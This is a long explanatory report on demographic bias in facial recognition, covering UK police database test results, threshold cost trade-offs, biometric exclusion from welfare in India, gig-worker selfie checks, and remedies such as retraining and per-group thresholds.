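The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It added about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

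With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, which are searches for people who were in the database. The differences appeared in the searches for people who weren't in the database. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at each threshold.

| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
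| All women | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| All men | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| All Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| All Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| All White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
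| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found statistically significant differences between women and men, between White people and the other two ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men. Volunteers aged 42 and over had a much lower rate than younger ones. The ethnic averages do not show that Black women account for most of the high rate among Black people at that threshold.

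The estimated rates for White and Black people at 0.80 differ by a factor of more than 100, but that factor is imprecise because the standard error of the White rate, 0.04 percentage points, is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, where there were many more errors to count, the factor is about 4.

At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it still missed 2.1% of the Asian people in the gallery, 8.7% of the White people and 13.1% of the Black people.

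The test was also easier than police work because the volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, and the gallery was less than a hundredth the size of the police database. By the formula, an FPIR of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would become about 19% with 19 million. This figure is only an illustration, because the laboratory tested a single gallery size and so couldn't check whether the software follows the formula, and because the police database contains a different mix of people.

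### Whose faces come up by mistake

In this kind of search, the person in the crime-scene picture is unknown, so a false positive mainly threatens somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated whose photographs would come up by mistake if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The table shows the result at a threshold of 0.70. Its first column is calculated from the arrest counts the laboratory used.

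| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

When the laboratory instead weighted all six groups equally, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. This is true of the totals, but the mix doesn't change the outcome of any single search. At 0.70, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the gallery returns somebody 71.6% of the time. The laboratory also kept the gallery balanced throughout, so these figures don't reflect the effect of who is in the real database.

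### The setting the police chose

The Home Office did not publish the threshold police used, but it said that at that setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. Differences between groups are large in that range. The Home Office acknowledged only that, in "a limited set of circumstances", some groups were more likely to appear wrongly in search results.

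Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

Fewer suspects can mean fewer correct leads, fewer wrong ones, or both. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and half of the people they are looking for are in the database. At the laboratory's rates, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would mean about 200 fewer searches with a result. Police would lose about 40 correct matches, but they would also avoid 163 searches that returned only wrong people. The actual balance between correct and wrong leads depends on how often the person is in the database, which the laboratory's test could not measure.

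### What happened next

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant variation between groups. It said operational testing would start early in 2026. In a second *Summary* (2025), it described a laboratory test of an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national face-matching service. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

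The old software was well behind its developer's current version. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) on 5 December. It called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

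The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police technology in November 2026. The police inspectorate published its findings a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. They also found custody photographs that police should have deleted. Each one enlarges the gallery, and the person in it can still come up as a suspect.

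## Who bears the cost of each error when no official decides?

British police are supposed to check every face their database returns before they act on it, but a passport gate, a pension app or a delivery company's log-in screen can act on the match score alone. The system's owner chooses the threshold score, which determines in advance how many honest people will be turned away, and often bears little of the harm to those people.

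### Putting a price on each error

Suppose that a share p of the people who try a gate are impostors, and the rest are honest. The gate accepts some impostors, at the false match rate (FMR), and rejects some honest people, at the false non-match rate (FNMR). The average cost of an attempt is:

Expected cost = p × FMR × (cost of a false match) + (1 − p) × FNMR × (cost of a false non-match)

Raising the threshold a little saves money overall only if:

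p × (fall in FMR) × (cost of a false match) > (1 − p) × (rise in FNMR) × (cost of a false non-match)

The owner should keep raising the threshold until the harm prevented by stopping more impostors equals the harm done by turning away more honest travellers. If the next step up would stop one more impostor and turn away 500 more honest travellers, it is worth taking only if a false match is more than 500 times as bad as a false non-match. The rule works as long as each step turns away more honest people per impostor stopped than the last, as happens with the invented bell curves centred on 30 and 70.

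The table shows rough total costs, using those curves, for a million people, of whom 1,000 are impostors. Each false non-match costs £1.

| Cost of one false match | Threshold 40 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £17,000 | £25,000 | £159,000 |
| £1,000 | £160,000 | £46,000 | £160,000 |
| £100,000 | £15.9 million | £2.3 million | £290,000 |

The software and the travellers are the same in every row, so whether a threshold of 40, 50 or 60 does the least total harm depends only on how bad a false match is thought to be. That is a policy question, which cannot be settled by testing accuracy.

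### Whose costs go into the sum?

The system's owner sets the threshold and may consider only its own costs when doing so. When a gate rejects an honest traveller, the border agency pays for a minute of an officer's time, but the traveller might miss a train.

In the middle row, a false match costs £1,000 and the best threshold is 50. If a rejection really costs £10, of which £9 falls on the traveller, counting the full £10 would lower the best threshold to about 44. The gate would then reject about 50 of every 10,000 honest people instead of 228, but it would accept 7.7% of impostors instead of 2.3%.

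An owner can also set its threshold too low. A bank has a reason to do so if its customers bear the loss when it accepts an impostor. The threshold that is best for the owner can therefore be too high or too low for everyone taken together.

### A gate with a million honest travellers

Averages also hide which travellers the errors affect most. Suppose a million honest people use a gate whose FNMR is 0.5% for group A and 1.5% for group B.

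| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest travellers | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| FNMR | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Wrongly rejected | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

Group B makes up a fifth of the travellers but 43% of the wrong rejections. The gate would still meet an overall limit of 1%, like the one for the European Union's Entry/Exit System, because the larger group's lower error rate brings down the average.

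If 100 impostors also try the gate, and choose their passports well enough that five get through, the gate makes 1,400 false rejections for every false match. Even if all 100 got through, false rejections would outnumber false matches by 70 to 1.

The count alone doesn't show which error matters more. One of the five impostors may be dangerous, and most of the 7,000 rejections may cause only short waits. With these numbers, the two errors do equal total harm if one false match is as bad as 1,400 false rejections. Impostors may also be rare partly because the gate is strict. The formula treats p as fixed, so it undervalues a high threshold wherever a lower one would lead more people to try impersonation.

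With the same numbers, the gate rejects 95 impostors and 7,000 honest travellers, so almost 99% of the people it rejects are honest. An owner who took each rejection as a sign of fraud would nearly always be wrong, unless impostors were far more common than they are here.

### The same error can help or harm

A false non-match at a passport gate burdens an honest traveller, but in other systems it can benefit the person who isn't matched. Grother and colleagues compare several uses, and the table lists the main consequences.

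| Use | Two different people match | One person's two images don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | A stranger gets into it | The owner has to try again or type a passcode |
| Entering a country | An impostor gets in | An honest traveller waits for an officer |
| Checking for duplicate visa or licence applications | An honest applicant looks like a fraudster | Somebody using a second name gets the document |
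| Watching for people on a list | An innocent passer-by comes under suspicion | A wanted person walks past |

In a search for visa or passport fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a missed match helps the person committing the fraud.

The large gaps in false match rates therefore affect people differently depending on what the matching is used for. Suppose an algorithm often confuses older Nigerian women with one another. In a search for duplicate applications, it will throw suspicion on honest women in that group. At a passport gate, the same women get through and may never notice a problem. But if one of them loses her passport, a thief of similar age and origin has a better chance of using it, so the gate protects her identity less well than other people's.

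### When does a second attempt help?

In NIST's announcement of its 2019 study, Grother said that a false negative in a one-to-one comparison "might be merely an inconvenience" and that a second attempt can usually fix it. This is surely right for many users. A traveller who blinked or forgot to take off a hat will probably pass next time.

If failures were independent, a second attempt would nearly solve the problem. At the gate with a million honest travellers, the 4,000 people wrongly rejected in group A would fall to 20, and the 3,000 in group B to 45. Group B's rejection rate would rise from three times group A's to nine times, but only 65 people in total would be wrongly rejected.

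Suppose instead that 2,000 people in group B fail every time, perhaps because their passport photographs predate surgery, and that 1,000 of the other 198,000 fail by chance on the first attempt. The FNMR is still 1.5%, but about 2,005 people remain outside after the second attempt, and 2,000 would remain after the tenth. Testers can't distinguish this gate from one where failures are independent using a single error rate. They would have to follow the same people through several attempts.

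Some evidence suggests that failures repeat. Face Equality International, which campaigns for people with facial differences, launched a survey in late 2024. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) reports 60 usable responses. Among respondents who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never, and the organisation's own page puts "never" at 12%. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so these figures can't give the failure rate for everyone with a facial difference. They do show that some people have a recurring problem that a stray blink doesn't explain.

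Some of these people never reach a comparison because they can't complete set-up. Che describes a Google Pixel owner with a small, receding jaw whose phone kept prompting them to raise their chin during set-up. The owner understood the instruction but couldn't satisfy it, and ended up using a fingerprint or a code. Another person's phone generally recognised them but had trouble at different stages of healing. Waiting might help that person even if retrying on the same morning doesn't.

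More attempts also give an impostor more chances. With an FMR of 0.05%, three independent attempts would give a random impostor about a 0.15% chance of being accepted. An owner who allows unlimited attempts has in effect lowered the threshold, but this doesn't help a person whose face consistently fails.

Someone the system keeps rejecting is most affected by what happens after the last attempt. A phone asks for a passcode, and a British passport gate sends the traveller to an officer, but an online check can end without offering an alternative. In India, banks and phone companies asked customers to blink at a camera to prove they were live, which some survivors of acid attacks could not do. They had documents and could appear on screen, but the software accepted only a blink. On 30 April 2025 the Supreme Court told the Reserve Bank of India to require other ways of proving presence. The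 Reserve Bank changed its rules that August, and by January 2026 the National Housing Bank was telling housing lenders to comply.

People also need a way to correct the record, because someone who passes the manual check today can fail again next month. Guild and Barclay describe this problem with Britain's digital immigration records, where the holder has to report an error and cannot speed up the review. The woman whose record showed her husband's face had indefinite leave to remain but could not prove to a new employer that she had the right to work.

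### Proving who you are from home

The US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal agency behind the sign-in service Login.gov, ran one of the largest public tests of how often honest people fail an online identity check. It recruited participants between August 2023 and April 2024. They used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for the 3,991 people who finished.

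| Product's code name | Honest people rejected | Groups with unusually high or low rates |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Lower for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Higher for Black people and for people with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

These rates are far above those in NIST's tests because they cover the whole process. A product could reject someone because of a poor photograph, a problem with the card, a failed check that the person was live, or a low similarity score. The researchers left identifying the cause to future work. The results therefore don't show that face matching failed for one American in ten, but a failure at any step can lock a person out of a benefit.

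"None" in the last column also doesn't rule out large differences between groups, because the researchers flagged a group only if its rejection rate fell outside a margin around the product's average. For Marmot the margin ran from 6% to 15%, so one group could have had more than twice another's rejection rate without being flagged. The darkest skin-tone group had only 576 people, and three other products' rejection rates for that group came close to the upper limit.

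The true rates for the public could be higher, because the analysis left out people who gave up partway, and they may have found the technology harder to use. The rates could also be lower, because participants weren't told whether they had passed and so couldn't respond to a rejection by cleaning the lens and trying again. In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA promised to analyze each step further and to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer rejections.

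Fatima and colleagues argue that a 10% error rate has to be compared with the alternatives. Applicants may find it less convenient to go to an office, and a fraudster can often supply somebody else's name, birth date and social security number. This is a good argument for offering the online check, but not for making it the only route. Login.gov has an in-person option, according to Che, but the rejected person then has to make the trip and prove their identity again. Nobody in the GSA study was waiting for a benefit, so the study can't show how long an in-person visit would delay one.

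### Rations, pensions and food for mothers

In India, an automated identity check can decide whether someone receives food or money. The government has collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from 1.4 billion residents for a digital identity system called Aadhaar, which it uses to verify people who claim public benefits.

The strongest evidence on both sides of the formula comes from subsidised food rations in the state of Jharkhand. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used large randomised and natural experiments to study stricter biometric requirements. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors disputed even the gain, calling the researchers' summary misleading and describing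 the reform as "pain without gain".

Automation in ration shops can also remove a fallback that used to exist. An attendant interviewed for People's Archive of Rural India's *When the man knows you, the machine doesn't* said she could not give rations to people who failed the fingerprint check, even if she had known them for a long time. They had to re-enrol their fingerprints at a government office. If worn skin had caused the failure, the new prints could fail too.

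In Rajasthan, pensioners must prove once a year that they are still alive. A postman used to bring the money in cash and take a thumbprint on paper. Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) reports figures from the state's data centre on the digital system that replaced this. Between January and April 2025, 76.27% of fingerprint requests and 69.11% of face requests to the department that runs pensions succeeded. The figures include other schemes, such as scholarships, and officials pointed out that one person may fail several times, so the failure rates don't show what share of pensioners lost their money.

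If attempts with a 69% success rate were independent, only about 3 people in 1,000 would fail five times in a row. But the same conditions can make one person fail repeatedly. One bedridden woman of about 90 was hard of hearing and could not follow the instruction to blink. The check failed repeatedly in her dark room. It worked only after her grandson carried her into the sunlight, and she will need to repeat it next year.

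ThePrint describes another elderly woman whom the system had recorded as dead, leaving her with the entire burden of proving that she was alive. Her family took her to a service centre at least four times, but her hands were too worn for the scanner. In 2023 the head of the village council certified in writing that she was alive, but she still did not get her pension of 1,000 rupees.

Nobody knows how many pensioners are in this position. The state cancelled payments to about 1.3 million of its more than 9 million pensioners in 2023–24, citing death or migration, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Only some of them had died or moved, and the records don't separate failed checks from other mistakes. An activist quoted in the same report complained that when a pensioner fails to authenticate, there is no log that she came.

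One-time passwords sent to a registered phone worked more than 90% of the time, but officials did not trust them, because a family could go on collecting a dead relative's pension until the next annual check. That risk is real, but a month's pension is the same sum whether it is wrongly paid or wrongly withheld. On money alone, the stricter check is worthwhile only if it stops at least one month of false payments for every month's pension it withholds from a living pensioner. The state would need to count the wrongful rejections to know whether it does.

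Face checks became compulsory in India's main nutrition scheme for mothers and young children in July 2025, after a pilot that began in August 2024. For *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 of the workers who hand out the food. They use a phone to compare each woman's face with her Aadhaar photograph, which may be years old. One worker asked women to remove headscarves, wipe off sweat and stand nearer the light, and a single match could take ten minutes.

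A woman in Bihar told Rizwan in November 2025 that she had gone four months without rations. She was nine months pregnant and anaemic. Twice she travelled four kilometres to update her photograph, and both times staff told her that the server was down. She expected her face to change again after the birth. In a case like hers, a second attempt at matching doesn't help until somebody replaces the reference image, and the replacement may work only temporarily.

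The workers also bear some of the cost. One spent nearly 1,000 rupees a month, out of pay of 10,500, taking women to an office with a good enough signal for the check. Others told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed the check and replace them with people who could pass.

By the end of 2025, about 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the face check. Rizwan describes the other 19 million as locked out, but failed face matches don't account for all of them. Many women could not get the one-time password required before the face scan, for instance because their husbands had the phone at a distant building site, and some centres had no food to distribute.

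The later figures look much better. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87% of 43.7 million active beneficiaries had completed the checks by June 2026, leaving 932,322 who had not. Two members of parliament asked how many people had lost or waited for food because of a failed check, and the ministry gave no number. It can't be worked out from the completion rate, because deleting a woman who fails the check removes her from the total and raises the rate. The total was 3.6 million lower in June than in December. Some children outgrow the scheme and the two totals may use different definitions, so the drop doesn't show how many people were deleted, but the high completion rate doesn't rule out deletions either.

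The government has added some fallbacks. A woman who can't come to the centre can nominate somebody else, and phones can match faces offline. Since February 2026, pregnant women and nursing mothers have been able to register with another document, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approves it. There is also a telephone helpline, but the women Rizwan interviewed had not heard of it.

### Locked out of work

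Delivery and taxi apps use drivers' selfies to check that the person working is the account holder. A driver who fails the check can lose a day's pay or the account itself.

Unlike a traveller who has several attempts and needs to pass only once, a courier who takes a selfie before each shift must pass every time. If the FNMR is 1% and errors are independent, an honest courier has about a 92% chance of at least one false rejection over a year of 250 shifts. A company that counts mismatches against people will therefore build up a record against many honest workers, and more quickly against those it checks more often.

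The best-known British case involves Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who began working for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. In Privacy International's *Pa's story*, he says the app asked him for pictures more often than it asked his colleagues. He called Uber, which told him everything was normal. In 2021 he lost access to his account, and he says an email accused him of letting somebody else use it.

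According to EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, Uber told the courier it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs. The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, paid for his case together with his union. The EHRC found that Uber had not told him about the process that led to his suspension or given him an effective way to challenge it. He got his account back and returned to work, but Uber never fully explained why.

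Uber disputes that a machine made the decision. It told BBC News that its checks include "robust human review" (*Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*), and told Silicon UK that automated face verification was not why the driver lost access (*Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition System*). But according to a passage quoted by the driver's union, the ADCU, the employment tribunal noted that the reasons Uber later gave for the deactivation were inconsistent with those it gave him at the time, an inconsistency Uber attributed to human error.

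Manjang filed his claim in October 2021. The tribunal refused Uber's request to dismiss it and scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024, more than three years later. Uber settled before the hearing. No court decided whether the software was biased or how large a part it played, so the case is better evidence about the burden of proof than about error rates. A courier with no access to the scores had to show that the company was wrong, and he says he could not have done it without a regulator, a union and lawyers.

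Others have had the same experience, though nobody has a good estimate of how common it is. Pulitzer Center's *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022) reports a survey of 150 Uber drivers in India, in which almost half had been locked out temporarily or permanently because of a problem with a selfie. The figure doesn't separate lockouts of a few minutes from permanent ones.

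The companies are responding to real fraud. In June 2026, CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* found people in California delivering food through rented or stolen accounts, which let them avoid background checks. Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats agreed to increase face checks in Britain after the government raised concerns about illegal working, according to Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged*.

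Where account sharing is common, p is larger and the formula supports a stricter threshold than at a passport gate. But suppose 2% of selfies come from people using someone else's account, the software catches all of them, and the FNMR is 1%. In 10,000 selfies, it would reject 200 account sharers and 98 honest couriers. About a third of the rejections would be wrong, so a rejection justifies asking for another selfie but not ending someone's job.

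### What automation saves

The first argument for automation is that it saves time. According to Che, Singapore's border agency says average clearance time at Changi Airport, where the gates no longer require a passport, fell from 25 seconds to 10. If a gate wrongly rejected 7,000 of a million travellers and saved the rest 15 seconds each, travellers as a whole would save time as long as each rejection delayed a traveller by less than about 35 minutes on average. A staffed desk beside the gates can easily keep the average delay below that.

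The saving depends on the whole system working. When the European Union began replacing passport stamps with its Entry/Exit System in October 2025, long queues formed at Frankfurt airport, the port of Dover and elsewhere. *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* (Chiusi, 2026) attributes them to technical faults and poorly trained staff, so the queues are not evidence that face matching is inaccurate. It also quotes Matija Kontak, a researcher at the University of Zagreb, who warns that even a small error rate across millions of crossings would give many thousands of people an unpleasant experience.

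Automation can also remove bad officials. A face algorithm doesn't get tired late in a shift or judge travellers by their accents. In Rajasthan, the postmen who used to deliver pensions sometimes asked for a bribe of 10 or 20 rupees. But the activist who recalled this preferred the old system, because pensioners could check the amount on a paper receipt and catch the postman, whereas under the digital system, he said, the pensioner "simply gets cut off".

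An owner can keep much of the benefit without changing the threshold by making false rejections less harmful to the people rejected. In advice based on more than a decade of research on Indian welfare, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar begin with safeguards against exclusion, including fallbacks that work offline. But an impostor who fails the face check can try the manual route, so someone has to watch it, which reduces the staff savings that are one reason for installing the machine.

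## Can the differences between groups be removed?

Developers and system owners can make the differences much smaller, but every remedy has a drawback, and some only move errors from one group to another. Grother and colleagues think it will be impossible to give all groups exactly the same false match rate (FMR). They suggest aiming for rates much closer than they are now.

### Buying a better algorithm

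The simplest remedy is to replace old software. A more accurate algorithm harms fewer people, even if the ratio of error rates between groups stays the same. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that let owners upgrade regularly. Each algorithm has its own scale of scores, so owners who upgrade also have to choose and test a new threshold.

Tests in Britain show how much the choice of algorithm can matter. The Cognitec software used on the police database had large gaps between groups at a threshold of 0.80. But Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm, tested for a planned national service, found everyone who was in the gallery and returned no false positives for any group across a range of thresholds. A test with no errors can't prove that the true error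 rate is zero. For example, after 1,000 independent searches without a false positive, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as CloudWalk's algorithm showed. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that different algorithms now led NIST's one-to-one tests but the disparities remained. Incentives may be part of the reason. Grother and colleagues say developers who enter these tests mainly want to reduce their overall false non-match rate (FNMR). A buyer who cares about the gap between groups therefore has to check the worst group's false match rate (FMR) and press the developer to lower it.

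Search algorithms have an extra advantage over passport gates that compare one traveller with the photo on one chip, because they can use the gallery to even out false positives. In NIST's 2019 study, search algorithms from Idemia, NEC and several other developers already had similar false positive rates across groups.

### Training on different faces

If a network confuses people in a group because it was trained on too few of them, adding more of their photographs may help. Grother and colleagues recommend more diverse training data from around the world, and results from the Chinese algorithms suggest that this can work. However, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) found that training on equal numbers from each group doesn't remove the differences between them.

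Some researchers argue that balancing mainly improves the average similarity score for pairs of different people, whereas false matches come from the rare pairs with unusually high scores. Two groups can have the same average but very different numbers of pairs above the threshold.

Their solution changes what the network learns from its mistakes. In standard training, the network learns to place each photograph near a central point for that person and away from other people's central points. But a gate compares photographs directly with each other, so Linghu and colleagues add a direct comparison to the training. It pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes photographs of different people apart, with a force that grows in proportion to:

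e^(s × similarity)

Here s is a fixed scale. If s were 50, a pair whose similarity was 0.1 higher than another's would be pushed about 150 times as hard. One version compares each photograph only with the ten most similar strangers from the same group in the current batch, which concentrates the training on likely false matches.

The researchers trained networks on a balanced set of 1.3 million photographs of more than 28,000 people, and also on an unbalanced set. They report that their method narrowed the gaps in both error rates more than balancing alone did, with competitive overall accuracy. The version that used the ten most similar strangers improved fairness most consistently. The method needs a group label for each person only during training. The experiments covered only ethnicity, so they don't show whether the method would help other groups, such as older women.

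The choice of photographs within a group also matters. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a network learns more from some of a group's photographs than from others. To balance the training data, the study replaced fixed ethnic categories with continuous scores and removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people, and two measures of bias fell.

Other researchers train networks to discard signs of sex or ethnicity. Linghu and colleagues note that this often lowers accuracy, because those signs help tell people apart.

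### Raising the threshold for everyone

An owner who can't change the software can still change the threshold. Grother and colleagues describe an owner who sets the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 5,000 and later discovers that a second group's FMR is five times as high.

An example with invented bell curves shows what the owner can do about the differences between groups. All the curves have a standard deviation of 10. The mated scores centre on 90 in both groups, X and Y. The non-mated scores centre on 30 in group X and 34.5 in group Y, so the software more often mistakes two strangers in group Y for the same person. The table gives the expected errors per 100,000 mated pairs and per 100,000 non-mated pairs.

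| Threshold | False matches in X | False matches in Y | False non-matches in X | False non-matches in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.4 for both | 20 | 100 | 695 | 695 |
| 69.9 for both | 3 | 20 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 65.4 for X, 69.9 for Y | 20 | 20 | 695 | 2,222 |

Raising the common threshold to 69.9 brings group Y's FMR down to 1 in 5,000, but it more than triples the false rejections in both groups. Out of a million honest travellers, the gate would turn away about 22,000 instead of 7,000. Group X's FMR also falls, to about 1 in 30,000, so the gap remains, with group Y's FMR now six times as high as group X's instead of five.

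British police tried raising the match threshold to reduce bias, then abandoned the change. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered the increase after a test revealed bias in the police database software in September 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return a potential match. The percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Police forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

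A high threshold can also create a gap in misses. At the strictest setting in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the same software missed Black people in the gallery far more often than Asian people. The setting also matters where staff review the matches, since *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that their success depends on the algorithm and its security configuration.

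Grother and colleagues accept that an owner may sometimes leave the threshold alone, for instance if the affected group is elderly people and the system controls entry to a nightclub. This spares everyone else extra rejections, but the few elderly members have less protection against impostors.

### Setting a threshold for each group

In the last row of the table, each group has its own threshold. Both groups now have an FMR of 1 in 5,000, and group X has no extra rejections. But the gate now rejects honest people in group Y three times as often as those in group X. Before the change, the two groups had the same FNMR. Separate thresholds avoid this problem only if group Y's mated scores are also higher than group X's, by about as much as its non-mated scores are.

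The gate would also need to know each traveller's group. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport that records, for example, that its holder is a middle-aged South Asian woman, so that the gate can look up her threshold. They discount the idea mainly because a black market in stolen passports might develop in some countries if criminals learned that those countries' passports had low thresholds. The gates' owners would also have to work out the thresholds through testing and build software that uses demographic information.

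The black-market argument is weaker if the thresholds are accurate. In the table, an impostor from group X with an X passport has the same 1 in 5,000 chance of matching as an impostor from group Y with a Y passport, and strangers from different groups rarely match.

Wrong labels are a more serious weakness. If someone from group Y has a passport labelled X, the gate applies the lower threshold, and a thief from group Y has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through with it. Labels based on nationality would often be wrong, because a country's citizens don't all share the same ancestry.

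Thresholds set for smaller groups, or even for each person, might fit people's faces better. *A framework for improving the performance of verification algorithms* (2014) argued for this but noted that it leaves less data for setting each threshold. At an FMR of 1 in 5,000, 50,000 comparisons would produce only about ten false matches.

There is also a legal objection. Discrimination law often restricts treating people differently because of their race or sex, even when the aim is to equalize results. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2024) use the term "differential treatment" for systems that take different actions depending on a person's group, such as a system with one model for male faces and another for female faces.

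### Which error rates should be equal?

When two groups share a threshold, their FMRs are equal only if the same proportion of each group's non-mated scores reaches it, and their FNMRs are equal only if the same proportion of each group's mated scores falls below it. Both conditions can hold at once, but they don't have to.

Separate thresholds can't equalize both rates if the software is better at telling people apart in one group, as it is for group X in the table. At any FMR, group Y has the higher FNMR. The owner could equalize the rates by making the system worse for group X, perhaps by turning away some of its honest members at random, but this wouldn't help anyone in group Y.

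Researchers disagree about what to prioritise. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) calls a system fair if groups share both rates at a given threshold, and scores how close a system comes:

Fairness = 1 − [α × (largest gap in FMR) + (1 − α) × (largest gap in FNMR)]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much false matches count, so choosing it is a decision about which errors matter. With the numbers in the table, separate thresholds score better than a common threshold of 65.4 only if α is above about 0.95, because the FMRs are much smaller than the FNMRs.

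*FairCal* (2021) argues that equal false positive rates often matter most in face recognition. This makes sense for a police watchlist, where a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. For a pension check, where a false rejection can stop someone's income, equal false non-match rates seem more important.

*FairCal* also discusses *calibration*, which means that a given estimate of match probability is equally reliable in every group. It cites earlier proofs that a system can't in practice have calibration, equal FMRs and equal FNMRs at once. One reason is that impostors may be more common in one group. Suppose both error rates are 1% in two groups, but impostors make 1% of the attempts in the first and 10% in the second. An accepted person in the second group is then about 11 times as likely to be an impostor as one in the first.

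Calibration is especially important when an examiner presents a match as evidence. The examiner can convert a similarity score into a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the score is if the images show the same person than if they show different people. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested this conversion on artificial faces. For CCTV stills, a single conversion for everybody overstated the evidence for Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European faces. The distortion varied between groups by a factor of about seven. A separate conversion for each group would reduce the distortion, but the examiner would again need to know the group.

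### Taking and storing better pictures

Better pictures mainly reduce false rejections. Many offices still use cameras that don't detect faces or adjust the exposure for them, so Grother and colleagues recommend cameras that do. Automatic quality checks can help too, but they need testing on different groups, as New Zealand's passport photo checker showed.

Compression can undo some of the benefit. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face images to 1,024 bytes and found that gaps between groups grew little or not at all with newer formats such as WebP, moderately with JPEG, and severely with JPEG 2000. The gap in false matches with JPEG 2000 was not unusual, so the main harm was extra false rejections. An agency could reduce this harm fairly cheaply by using another format.

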